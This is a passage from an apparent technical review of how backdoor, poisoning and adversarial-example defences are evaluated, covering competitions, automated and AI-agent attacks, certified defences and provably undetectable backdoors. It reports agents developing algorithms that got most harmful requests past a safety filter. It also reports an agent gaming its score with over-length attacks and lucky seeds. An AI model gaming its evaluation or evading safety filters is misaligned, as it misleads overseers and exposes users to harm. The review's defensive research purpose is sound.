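A fairer scoring system would require detectors to return the trigger they found. The tester could then try each trigger on fresh inputs and separate the false alarms with a working trigger from those without one. A buyer might want to reject a model with a working trigger even though it counts as a false alarm. An immune-inspired detector that reports only an anomaly score could not benefit from this, because it gives the tester no trigger to check.

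### Weak backdoors

TrojAI's official test sets left out many weaker backdoors because models had to meet minimum standards, including a high attack success rate. This made the labels more reliable but may have made the backdoors easier to detect. A backdoor that works one time in five may still be enough for an attacker who can try it repeatedly.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested the backdoor detectors on models that NIST had trained but rejected. In the August 2023 question-answering round, a backdoor needed a success score above 0.75 to qualify, and most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did nearly as well on the rejected models as on the accepted ones, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

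The result was different in an April 2024 round on language models, where every trigger in a model had to work more than 95% of the time to qualify. Detectors from four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 on the official test set of only 12 models, so the test could not distinguish between them. On 12 models with only somewhat weaker backdoors, the four detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing.

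### The Anti-BAD challenge

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2025), short for Anti-Backdoor, was a competition on removing backdoors from language models, held for the 2026 IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It had two tasks in each of three areas: generating English text, classifying English text, and classifying text in more than 35 languages. For each task, entrants received three backdoored models of the same design, based on families such as Llama and Qwen.

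Entrants to the Anti-BAD Challenge knew that every model had a backdoor, but not what the trigger was. They had no training data or clean version of the model. According to *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, they could practise on labelled clean and poisoned examples during a development phase, which ran from November 2025 to the end of January 2026. The organisers then released new models and new inputs without answers. The *Starter Kit* allowed 270 submissions in the development phase but only 14 in the test phase, which left much less room for trial and error.

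The Anti-BAD Challenge protected its test data less strictly than TrojAI did. Entrants ran the models themselves and submitted the outputs, so they could study the test inputs, some of which contained triggers. A team could have searched those inputs for odd recurring phrases, which a buyer checking a model before any attack could not do. As a partial safeguard, the *Competition Rules* required the top three teams to submit their code and a report on their method.

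The organisers published two scoring formulas. The task description gives the score as performance on clean inputs minus attack success rate. The results page uses a geometric mean:

$$\text{score}=\sqrt{U\times M}$$

where U is the model's usefulness on clean inputs and M measures how well the defence suppresses the backdoor. If M is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails, the choice of formula can change the winner. A defence with 80% on both measures gets 80 from the geometric mean, while one with 95% usefulness and 66% suppression gets 79. Under subtraction, the second defence wins by 61 to 60.

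The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) announced its results on 18 February. It scored each task with a geometric mean and averaged the scores across the six tasks. The clean reference in the table is a model trained without any backdoor. The baseline defence averages the weights of the three backdoored models.

| Entry | Development phase, overall | Test phase, overall | Development phase, second multilingual task | Test phase, second multilingual task |
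|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT | 93.10 | 90.98 | 92.49 | 76.21 |
| UNIST | 91.54 | 87.07 | 92.16 | 68.33 |
| ptrcklv | 89.97 | 86.76 | 91.15 | 67.32 |
| Clean reference | 90.51 | 87.45 | 91.32 | 71.14 |
| Baseline | 87.38 | 81.15 | 89.64 | 62.44 |

All three leading teams scored lower in the test phase, especially on the second multilingual task. Most of the fall came from a harder task, since the clean reference, which nobody had tuned against a backdoor, also lost 20 points on it. Without that reference, readers could not have separated the effect of difficulty from overfitting to the development models. The winning team's overall lead over the clean reference grew from 2.6 points to 3.5, while UNIST went from one point ahead to slightly behind.

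A repaired model can beat the clean reference, a model that never had a backdoor, probably because entrants had three models to combine and combinations often outperform single models. Even the simple baseline beat the clean reference on both text-generation tasks, scoring 91.2 to 87.3 on the first.

Anti-BAD's entrants knew very little about the poisons. By contrast, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave defenders full knowledge of the poison, and none of the 11 data-level defences they tested reliably removed it. Such tests help to explain a failure, because if a filter fails even with a full description of the poison, more examples alone would probably not fix it.

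### A second round against the frozen leaders

A good score on a sequestered set is strong evidence that the designers did not tune their defence to those particular poisons. It is much weaker evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who has studied it, because the organiser usually creates the poisons before seeing the entries. For example, averaging the weights of three models should dilute a backdoor that only one of them has. An attacker who knew the defender would do this could plant the same backdoor in all three.

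TrojAI's testing was partly adaptive. When preparing a November 2023 round on Android malware, the testers ran existing detection methods on their poisoned models to make sure the round would be difficult. The best method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the attacks. However, the testers did not try their attacks against the detectors that teams later submitted. Reese and colleagues list adaptive triggers as a subject for future research.

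A second round could close this gap. After the first deadline, the organiser would freeze the leading entries and give their code and settings to a separate attack team. That team would design new poisons for each entry under the original threat model, and the organiser would test the frozen entries against them. TrojAI already had much of what this would require. Official entries had to include a way to retrain the detector on a new collection of models, so the organiser could rerun an old entry without its designers' help.

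The second round would also need new clean models. An attack team might hide a backdoor by changing how it trains the model, perhaps with stronger adversarial training. If only the poisoned models used the new method, a detector could score well by recognising the method instead of the backdoor. Training clean models in the same way would prevent this and show whether the change causes false alarms.

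The computing needed would be manageable for small models. TrojAI's simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, training fifty poisoned and fifty clean models for each of three leading entries would take at most 3,000 processor-hours, or about eight days on 16 processors. The attack team would need more time to search for good poisons, and for large language models even the final training runs could require too much computing.

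To test an immune-inspired filter, the organiser would hide training sets instead of finished models. The submitted filter would select the examples to keep, and the organiser would train a network on them, then measure clean accuracy and attack success. If the system has a memory, as RAILS does, freezing the system should mean fixing its code and starting state while letting the memory change as it would in use.

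## Attacks run by automated tools and AI agents

If an expert attack team spends a month on one defence and an afternoon on another, the second will probably look stronger, even if the team meant to be fair. An automatic attacker could treat every defence alike. Evasion researchers have tried this approach since 2020, first with a fixed package of attacks and later with AI agents that write a new attack for each defence.

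### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Croce and Hein had found that researchers often tested defences badly even when they tried to follow the evasion checklist. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

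Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with steps twice as large as the limit ε so that they search widely. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. They then continue from the best image found so far.

One version uses the standard loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is extremely confident. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

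$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{\text{highest score of any wrong class}-\text{score of the correct class}}{\text{highest score}-\text{third-highest score}}$$

Logits are the scores that the network gives to the classes before it turns them into probabilities. If a photograph of a stop sign scores 10 for "stop", 4 for "yield" and 2 for "speed limit", the DLR loss is (4 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.75. If the network multiplied all its scores by 1,000, it would make the same decisions and the DLR loss would still be −0.75, but the cross-entropy gradient would vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

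The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to an image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three of the defences that Croce and Hein tested.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Combined |
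|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

A tester who used only PGD with cross-entropy would have ranked the Pang defence first by a wide margin, although it has no robustness.

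Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that don't use randomness. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack soon became the default. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists the AutoAttack accuracy of more than 120 defences. The leaderboard also lists the best known estimate of each defence's accuracy, which can be lower if someone has found a stronger attack.

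### Defences that AutoAttack misjudges

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and said it was not the ultimate attack. It cut the robust accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network to 18.5%, from the 52.4% that Croce and Hein quote for the network's designers, but a hand-built attack by Tramèr and colleagues cut it to 0.16%. Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, FAB failed on every image, and the one that didn't use gradients did better than the three that did, which was a warning sign of gradient masking.

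Randomised defences need a different version of AutoAttack, which averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB. Twenty may be too few, since Zhang and colleagues needed about 100 against *Ensemble everything everywhere*. In *Auto-ART*, a single-author review, Talluri (2026) reports a similar problem with defences that clean images using a generative model. These defences looked robust because testers had computed the gradients incorrectly and used too few random samples.

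AutoAttack searches only for inputs that a model misclassifies. If a defence rejects suspicious images, as an immune-inspired detector would, AutoAttack does not search for images that also evade the detector. It cannot test a defence against poisoning because it changes inputs but not training data.

AutoAttack is a fixed attack that designers can run as often as they like, so they may end up tuning a defence until AutoAttack fails.

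### "Cannot be automated"

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they broke. They sorted their methods into six themes, and even the most common, attacking the whole defence at once, was part of only seven of the thirteen attacks.

Some of the attacks depended on noticing an oddity in the code. One defence took the exponential of its scores and then the logarithm of the result. These operations cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once Tramèr and colleagues removed them. A person reading the code can see that the operations are redundant, but a fixed attack package runs against the defence as written.

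*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that splits known adaptive attacks into reusable parts and searches for a combination that suits the defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Its designers still thought that inventing truly new attacks could not yet be fully automated.

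Tramèr and colleagues make a strong argument against any single attack recipe, but it is weaker against an AI agent (a language model that can read files, run code and revise its work), because an agent can write a different attack for each defence.

### AutoAdvExBench

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could break defences. (Carlini also led the 2019 checklist, with a different team.) The agent receives a defence's code, the paper describing it, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it may change them. It must return an altered version of each image. The attack counts as a success if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

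The team started with 612,495 papers and used software to narrow them down to 1,652 that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. From these, they selected by hand 211 varied defences with public code. Most still would not run after a few hours' work, often because they relied on outdated software. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team then added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose teachers had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse.

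The agent first gets the defence to run in a standard form, then makes it possible to compute gradients, tries FGSM, and extends that to PGD. In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and for the strongest combination of agents.

| Agent | Teaching examples broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
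| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the teaching examples, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Testing an agent on teaching examples would therefore reveal little about how well it attacks research code.

Weak agents only partly explain the low rates on research code, because the collection includes several forms of adversarial training that may be impossible to break by this standard. One of them, TRADES, kept 53% accuracy under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests, well over half its clean accuracy of 85%. The best agent reduced its accuracy to 57%, which is close to AutoAttack's result but counts as a failure.

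Two of the defences are modelled on nerve cells or eye movements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the accuracy of one, a k-winners-take-all network, from 85.0% to 2.0%, so an agent had automated at least one of the attacks on these defences. The best agent attack on the other, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, cut accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%.

### Newer agents

The Opus 4 results date from mid-2025. In April 2026, Talluri still listed the gap between exercises and real code as an open problem, but relied on the early AutoAdvExBench figures. Stronger models have come out since, so 37% is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of what agents can do now.

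The clearest evidence of progress comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 published attack algorithms, a scoring script and a fixed computing budget, and asked them to write better algorithms. One target was a filter that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing algorithm got 48% of held-out harmful requests past the filter, while algorithms from two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 got 75% and 80% past it. Algorithms that agents had developed on unrelated models also succeeded every time against a model hardened against prompt injection, while the best existing method, after tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

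The agents mostly recombined and tuned known methods, much as the 2021 tool did, and performed far worse without the library of earlier attacks. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand attacks of this kind. More demanding tests may still need people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that expert humans routinely found attacks on language models where automated methods had failed.

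*AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes agents that design triggers, write poisoned training examples for language models and refine them without human help. This automates the production of poisons, but the attack would be adaptive only if the agent also studied a particular defence and changed the poisons to get past it.

### Equal effort

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that uneven computing budgets and unverified attack code bias robustness tests. Agents make uneven budgets easier to avoid, because a tester can give every defence the same agent, instructions and budget, and publish all three. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, comes close to this. In its tests, a language model optimised three published attacks separately against each defence, using feedback from that defence and the same set of tasks.

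Repeating an automated attack is also cheap. In the first AutoAdvExBench experiments, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so ten attempts on each of 20 defences would cost between about $100 and $750. Results vary enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 2.0% when working alone, but only to 58.4% when a second model advised it. A designer who ran only the second set-up could have reported that the network was fairly robust.

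Spending the same effort on attacking each defence does not guarantee equally strong tests. None of the agents in the first version of AutoAdvExBench broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old programming library, because they kept calling functions that it doesn't have. A defence could therefore have scored well because its code was old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research implementations, and in 29 of those cases it never obtained a usable gradient. To compare the defences rather than their software, the tester should first get each one running in a current library and confirm that the agent can operate it.

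### When the agent fails

When an agent fails to break a defence, the defence may be sound, but it is often more likely that the agent missed a weakness. The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* lost little accuracy when agents attacked it, but lost most of its accuracy when Zhang and colleagues did. Agents also failed to break three defences that Tramèr and colleagues had broken by hand. One of these uses error-correcting codes, and the strongest agent attack left it with 62.9% accuracy.

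An agent's failed attack is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how often the same agent breaks comparable defences with known weaknesses. Suppose that 90 of 100 new defences have a weakness an expert could exploit, and that the agent finds it in 30 of those 90. The agent then fails on 70 defences, of which only 10 are sound, so surviving the attack raises the probability that a defence is sound from 10% to about 14%. If the agent could break 81 of the 90, survival would raise that probability to about 53%.

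The tester should also check whether the defended system can still do ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automatic attacker that roughly doubled the success of prompt injection against some defences but had little effect on two, Progent and ROPE. In one set of tests, models protected by Progent completed fewer than 7% of ordinary tasks. ROPE did not reduce task completion this severely, so its result is more encouraging, though another attacker might still succeed more often against it.

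### What the agent already knows

Tramèr and colleagues published their attack on k-winners-take-all, with code, five years before AutoAdvExBench, so Claude may have learned from it in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that such knowledge had inflated their results much, because success rates were low and did not improve significantly when they gave an agent the paper describing the attack. Both reasons become weaker as agents improve.

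A successful attack still counts if the agent had prior knowledge of the defence, since a real attacker can read the same papers, but that knowledge distorts comparisons. An older defence with a published successful attack faces a better-informed agent than one released last week, so the newer defence may score higher only because nobody has studied it yet. Testers can reduce this advantage by comparing defences of similar age, or by also having people attack the new one.

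### Checking the agent's work

An agent told to lower a score may break the rules to do so. In one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began using attack texts over the length limit and searching for lucky random seeds. Its training score improved greatly, but the attacks did not work better on held-out targets. In another run, an agent found a second agent's solutions on the same computers and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run because attempts that share ideas are not independent.

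AutoAdvExBench makes cheating easier to detect because the agent submits altered images that a separate program can check. Zhang and colleagues arranged a similar check after the bug in their first attack. Readers can inspect the agents' work in the public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success in their benchmark does not conclusively refute a defence, because they may have used a simplified version of it or poor settings.

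For poisoning, the separate program would have to check the number of poisons, their labels and whether changes to the data stay within any limit. It would then have to train new networks with the defence in place, using random seeds the agent has not seen. The budget should also specify how many networks the agent may train while searching for poisons.

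## Proofs that replace or limit testing

Even if a person or an AI agent tries hard to break a defence and fails, a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction, so evaluators do not have to guess what the strongest such attack would be.

Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy under the worst possible poison, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier keeps 80% accuracy under the strongest known poison, and its certified accuracy, the share of its answers that are both correct and certified, is 50%. Its accuracy under the worst possible poison is then between 50% and 80%. A stronger attack may lower the upper bound, but no attack within the limits the certificate covers can push accuracy below 50%.

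### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give such a guarantee for deep networks trained on poisoned data. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. Sort the training images into k parts using a hash, a fixed rule that turns each image into a number. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
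2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Show each new image to all k networks and return the class with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the image, so an image that an attacker adds lands in one part and can influence only one network, however the attacker designed it. The other networks are exactly the same as they would have been without it, provided that training is repeatable. Levine and Feizi make training repeatable by sorting the images within each part and fixing the random seed.

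Suppose 100 networks look at a stop sign, and 70 vote for "stop", 20 for "speed limit" and 10 for other classes. At worst, an added image turns one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the lead of 50 by two. After 25 insertions the vote stands at 45 to 45. The prediction survives all 25 if ties go to "stop", but only 24 if ties go to "speed limit". In general, the number of insertions that a prediction is certain to survive is

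$$\bar\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here c is the winning class and n is the number of votes for a class. The term in square brackets adds 1 if the rival class has a lower index than the winner, because Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower index.

Adding or removing an image counts as one change. Altering an image counts as two, because the original may disappear from one part and the new version may appear in another. A prediction that survives 25 insertions is therefore certain to survive only 12 altered images.

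The proof also covers removing poisons, which is useful because a developer may receive data that is already poisoned. If networks trained on the received data vote 70 to 20, deleting up to 24 poisons would not change the result. A developer who is confident that the data contains no more than 24 can treat the answer as the one that clean data would have given. That answer can still be wrong, since the certificate rules out only errors caused by the attacker.

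*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting protects against backdoors only under the extra condition that the trigger fails on a model trained without poison. If clean networks already misread a stop sign with a yellow square on it, the attacker doesn't need to poison anything.

### The price of the guarantee

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German road signs in 43 classes. The fourth column of the table gives the number of insertions or removals at which certified accuracy is 50%. Training time is the total for all the networks on one graphics processor.

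| Data set | Parts | Clean accuracy | Poisons at 50% certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Road signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

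Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that a network trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and combining the votes of thousands of such networks gives a strong guarantee. On CIFAR-10, each of 50 networks trains on about 1,000 photographs and is right 56% of the time on its own. Splitting the data among 250 networks lowers that accuracy to 35%, and the extra votes no longer make up for the networks' mistakes.

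Nine poisoned images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues found that researchers usually test backdoor defences at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%, and 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. DPA with 50 parts can never certify a prediction against more than 25 poisoned images, so it guarantees nothing at the usual rates, although real attacks might still fail against it. Training is quick, but the system must then run every network on every new image.

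The guarantee is also conservative, because it allows for an attacker who chooses a different set of poisons for each test image, whereas a real poisoner has to use one set for all of them. It also assumes that a single poison is enough to control a network's output.

Guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the networks can then learn to recognise visual patterns from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need splitting. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 50% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against up to 392 changed labels, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%. This threat model excludes clean-label poisoners, like the one who altered dog pictures to make a fish look like a dog, because they change the images.

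### Certificates since DPA

Later work has changed how the networks share data and how they vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each piece of the training set contribute to more than one network in a fixed pattern. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes, based on the networks' scores for those classes, which an ordinary vote does not use.

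Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one changed label is enough to switch a model's vote. They calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change in each part of the training data to switch the vote of the model trained on it, then find the smallest total that changes the overall result. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 for "stop", with ties going to "stop". The attacker has to switch four votes, so the older proof certifies the prediction against three changed labels. If switching each model takes 20 changed labels, the attacker needs 80, and the new method certifies the prediction against 79.

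With one type of model on CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified predictions against a median of 219 changed labels when they split the training data into 10 parts, but only 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Splitting the data too finely therefore wastes some of the robustness of a model that is hard to mislead. The 219 is still lower than Levine and Feizi's 392, but it required far fewer models. A single model of another type, trained on the unsplit data, kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi could certify nothing beyond 500.

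These calculations cover only attacks that change labels, and they are exact only for infinitely wide networks, whose training follows simpler equations. For real networks they are approximations that improve with width.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) presents a certified defence for models such as CLIP, which developers can adapt to a new task with a handful of examples. With three poisoned images among those examples, certified accuracy was 96% on CIFAR-FS and 92% on Tiered-ImageNet, two image datasets for this kind of task. With seven, a variant of the method still had 48% certified accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet, while DPA and the other methods compared had 0%.

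Another approach follows training step by step and calculates limits on where poisons could move the model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies this to fine-tuning a medical-image classifier on a rare class it had not seen before. Small changes, just over 0.02 in size, to about 500 training samples were enough to bring the guaranteed accuracy below that of the model before fine-tuning. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the limits from an earlier method of this type were too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

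Researchers have also applied voting beyond images. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats a language model's choice of each token as a classification, so models trained on separate parts of the text can vote on it. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the proof to networks of linked items. The proof allows items to depend on one another as long as changing one does not move any other item into a different part.

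### Nearest neighbours and cloned votes

A nearest-neighbour classifier already decides by vote, so the winning label's lead can certify its prediction. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, point out that a poisoned image close to the one being classified can replace at most one neighbour, which again narrows the lead by at most two votes. If the top two labels receive 70 and 20 of 100 votes, the prediction survives 25 poisoned images when ties favour the original label, and 24 otherwise. Altering an existing image also replaces at most one neighbour, so here it counts as one poison rather than two.

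They also studied a version in which every training image within a fixed distance votes. This version allows a joint guarantee for several test images. For example, if three poisons can change either of two predictions but not both, at least one of the two is certain to stay the same.

Jia and colleagues set up the classifiers to have similar clean accuracy and let the attacker alter 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images in any way. The fixed-distance classifier's certified accuracy was 40.8 percentage points above DPA's, which must have been zero because 2,500 parts can certify at most 1,250 single changes, or 625 altered images. On CIFAR-10, comparing images by CLIP's features instead of simple outlines raised certified accuracy at 500 poisoned images by 43 percentage points, but this result depends on CLIP itself being free of poison.

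RAILS, the immune-inspired image classifier, also starts from nearest neighbours, but it then clones and mutates them, so the proof no longer applies. Suppose it finds ten neighbours in each of ten classes, breeds them into a population of 1,000 and lets the closest 50 vote. An attacker who knows the target adds an exact copy of it to the training set with the wrong label. The copy's activations match the target's, so it has the highest possible affinity and RAILS favours it as a parent in every generation. Its descendants could cast most of the 50 votes. In a plain nearest-neighbour classifier with 5,000 neighbours, the same poison would have one vote. This attack has not been tested, but the argument follows from the published design and is enough to show that Jia and colleagues' theorem does not carry over to RAILS.

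Limiting each training image's descendants would only partly repair the proof. If each image could supply at most five voters, a poisoned image could directly change up to five votes. It would also compete with clean images for places as parents, so it could affect which of them reproduce.

Putting all of RAILS inside DPA would work better. The developer would split the training images by hash, build a separate RAILS on each part with fixed random seeds, and combine their predictions by vote. Levine and Feizi's proof allows any repeatable learning method inside a part, so RAILS could still use cloning and mutation. The underlying networks would also have to train on separate parts or on trusted data. Using 50 parts would take up to five seconds per image at RAILS's published speed, and each system would have far fewer neighbours to choose from. The memory would have to stay off, because a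 poisoned memory could influence all 50 parts.

### Attackers who adapt during training

A defence that keeps learning from new data needs a different kind of guarantee, since the attacker can watch the model change and choose each poison accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study a model that updates after every example:

$$\theta_{t+1}=F(\theta_t,z_t)$$

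where θ is the model's parameters and z is the new example. With a fixed probability ε, the attacker supplies that example. They know the current parameters and the whole history of training, and may choose anything from an allowed set, such as all inputs below a certain size. Their aim is to make the model's average loss ℓ as high as possible in the long run.

The certificate is an upper limit on that average:

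$$\text{average loss}\le\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

Here θ′ is the model after the next update, z is the attacker's example, and the function λ gives each possible model a score. "Sup" means the highest value over all models and all permitted poisons. At every step, the loss is at most this limit plus the expected fall in the score. Over a long run, the rises and falls in the score cancel out, so the average loss is at most the limit.

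A running average of ratings is a simple case. Each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest rating. Ratings range from −10 to 10, honest ones average zero, and an attacker who supplies 5% of them wants to push the average up. The loss is the average θ, and the score is 10θ. After an update, the expected score is at most 9θ + 0.5, because the attacker adds at most 5% of 10. The limit is therefore 9θ + 0.5 + θ − 10θ = 0.5. The running average cannot be more than 0.5 too high in the long run, whatever the attacker's timing.

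For harder problems, Bose and colleagues use a computer to search for the quadratic score that gives the lowest limit. They also use the certificate to design the defence, choosing settings such as the learning rate and regularisation strength on related tasks to balance ordinary performance against the guaranteed limit. In one experiment, they chose the settings using pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then tested a classifier that had to distinguish 1 from 7.

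They ran similar experiments on clothing and CIFAR-10 images, with attackers who supplied 1–5% of the data. FGSM, PGD and changed labels all did less damage than the certified maximum, as a valid certificate requires. They also trained a model to score the helpfulness and correctness of chatbot answers, a task in which anonymous users often supply the feedback. Badly chosen settings left this model open to attack, and its certificate was correspondingly poor.

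The certificates cover only linear classifiers and the estimation of averages, although the reward model takes its inputs from a fixed deep network. Bose and colleagues leave the training of deep networks to future work. An immune-inspired memory would need its own analysis, because one stored example can change which later examples the system stores.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

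Other proofs set limits on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows two ways a dishonest company can hide a backdoor in a model that a customer pays it to train.

One backdoor uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company supplying the model adds a signature checker to it, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. A customer who can only send inputs and read the answers has no practical way to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Much of cryptography needs the same assumption. A customer who inspects the model's code might notice the checker.

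The other construction stays hidden even when someone inspects the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, and ordinary training sets only the output weights. The company draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input shifts each hidden unit's cosine function by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the network's decision. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would require an efficient solution to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of the same problems to protect data against quantum computers.

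*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks with a random first layer and some limits on the later layers. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether such a network has a backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The paper also reports a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction, where someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

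These results rule out a general test that could clear any model from an untrusted trainer, which was roughly the task that TrojAI set. Detecting poisoned data may still be possible, because the attackers in both papers control the random numbers used in training or the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted through data alone would probably be detectable.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker's network needed to learn the trigger can train a network to recognise it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models using lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with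 85–93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and someone checking a training set for unknown poison usually has none.

A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. Each attempt takes three calls, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right. The proofs for machine learning require the correct answers to follow a similarly simple rule, such as a nearly linear one, and nobody has shown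 that the labels of road signs do.

### Poison that looks like a natural feature

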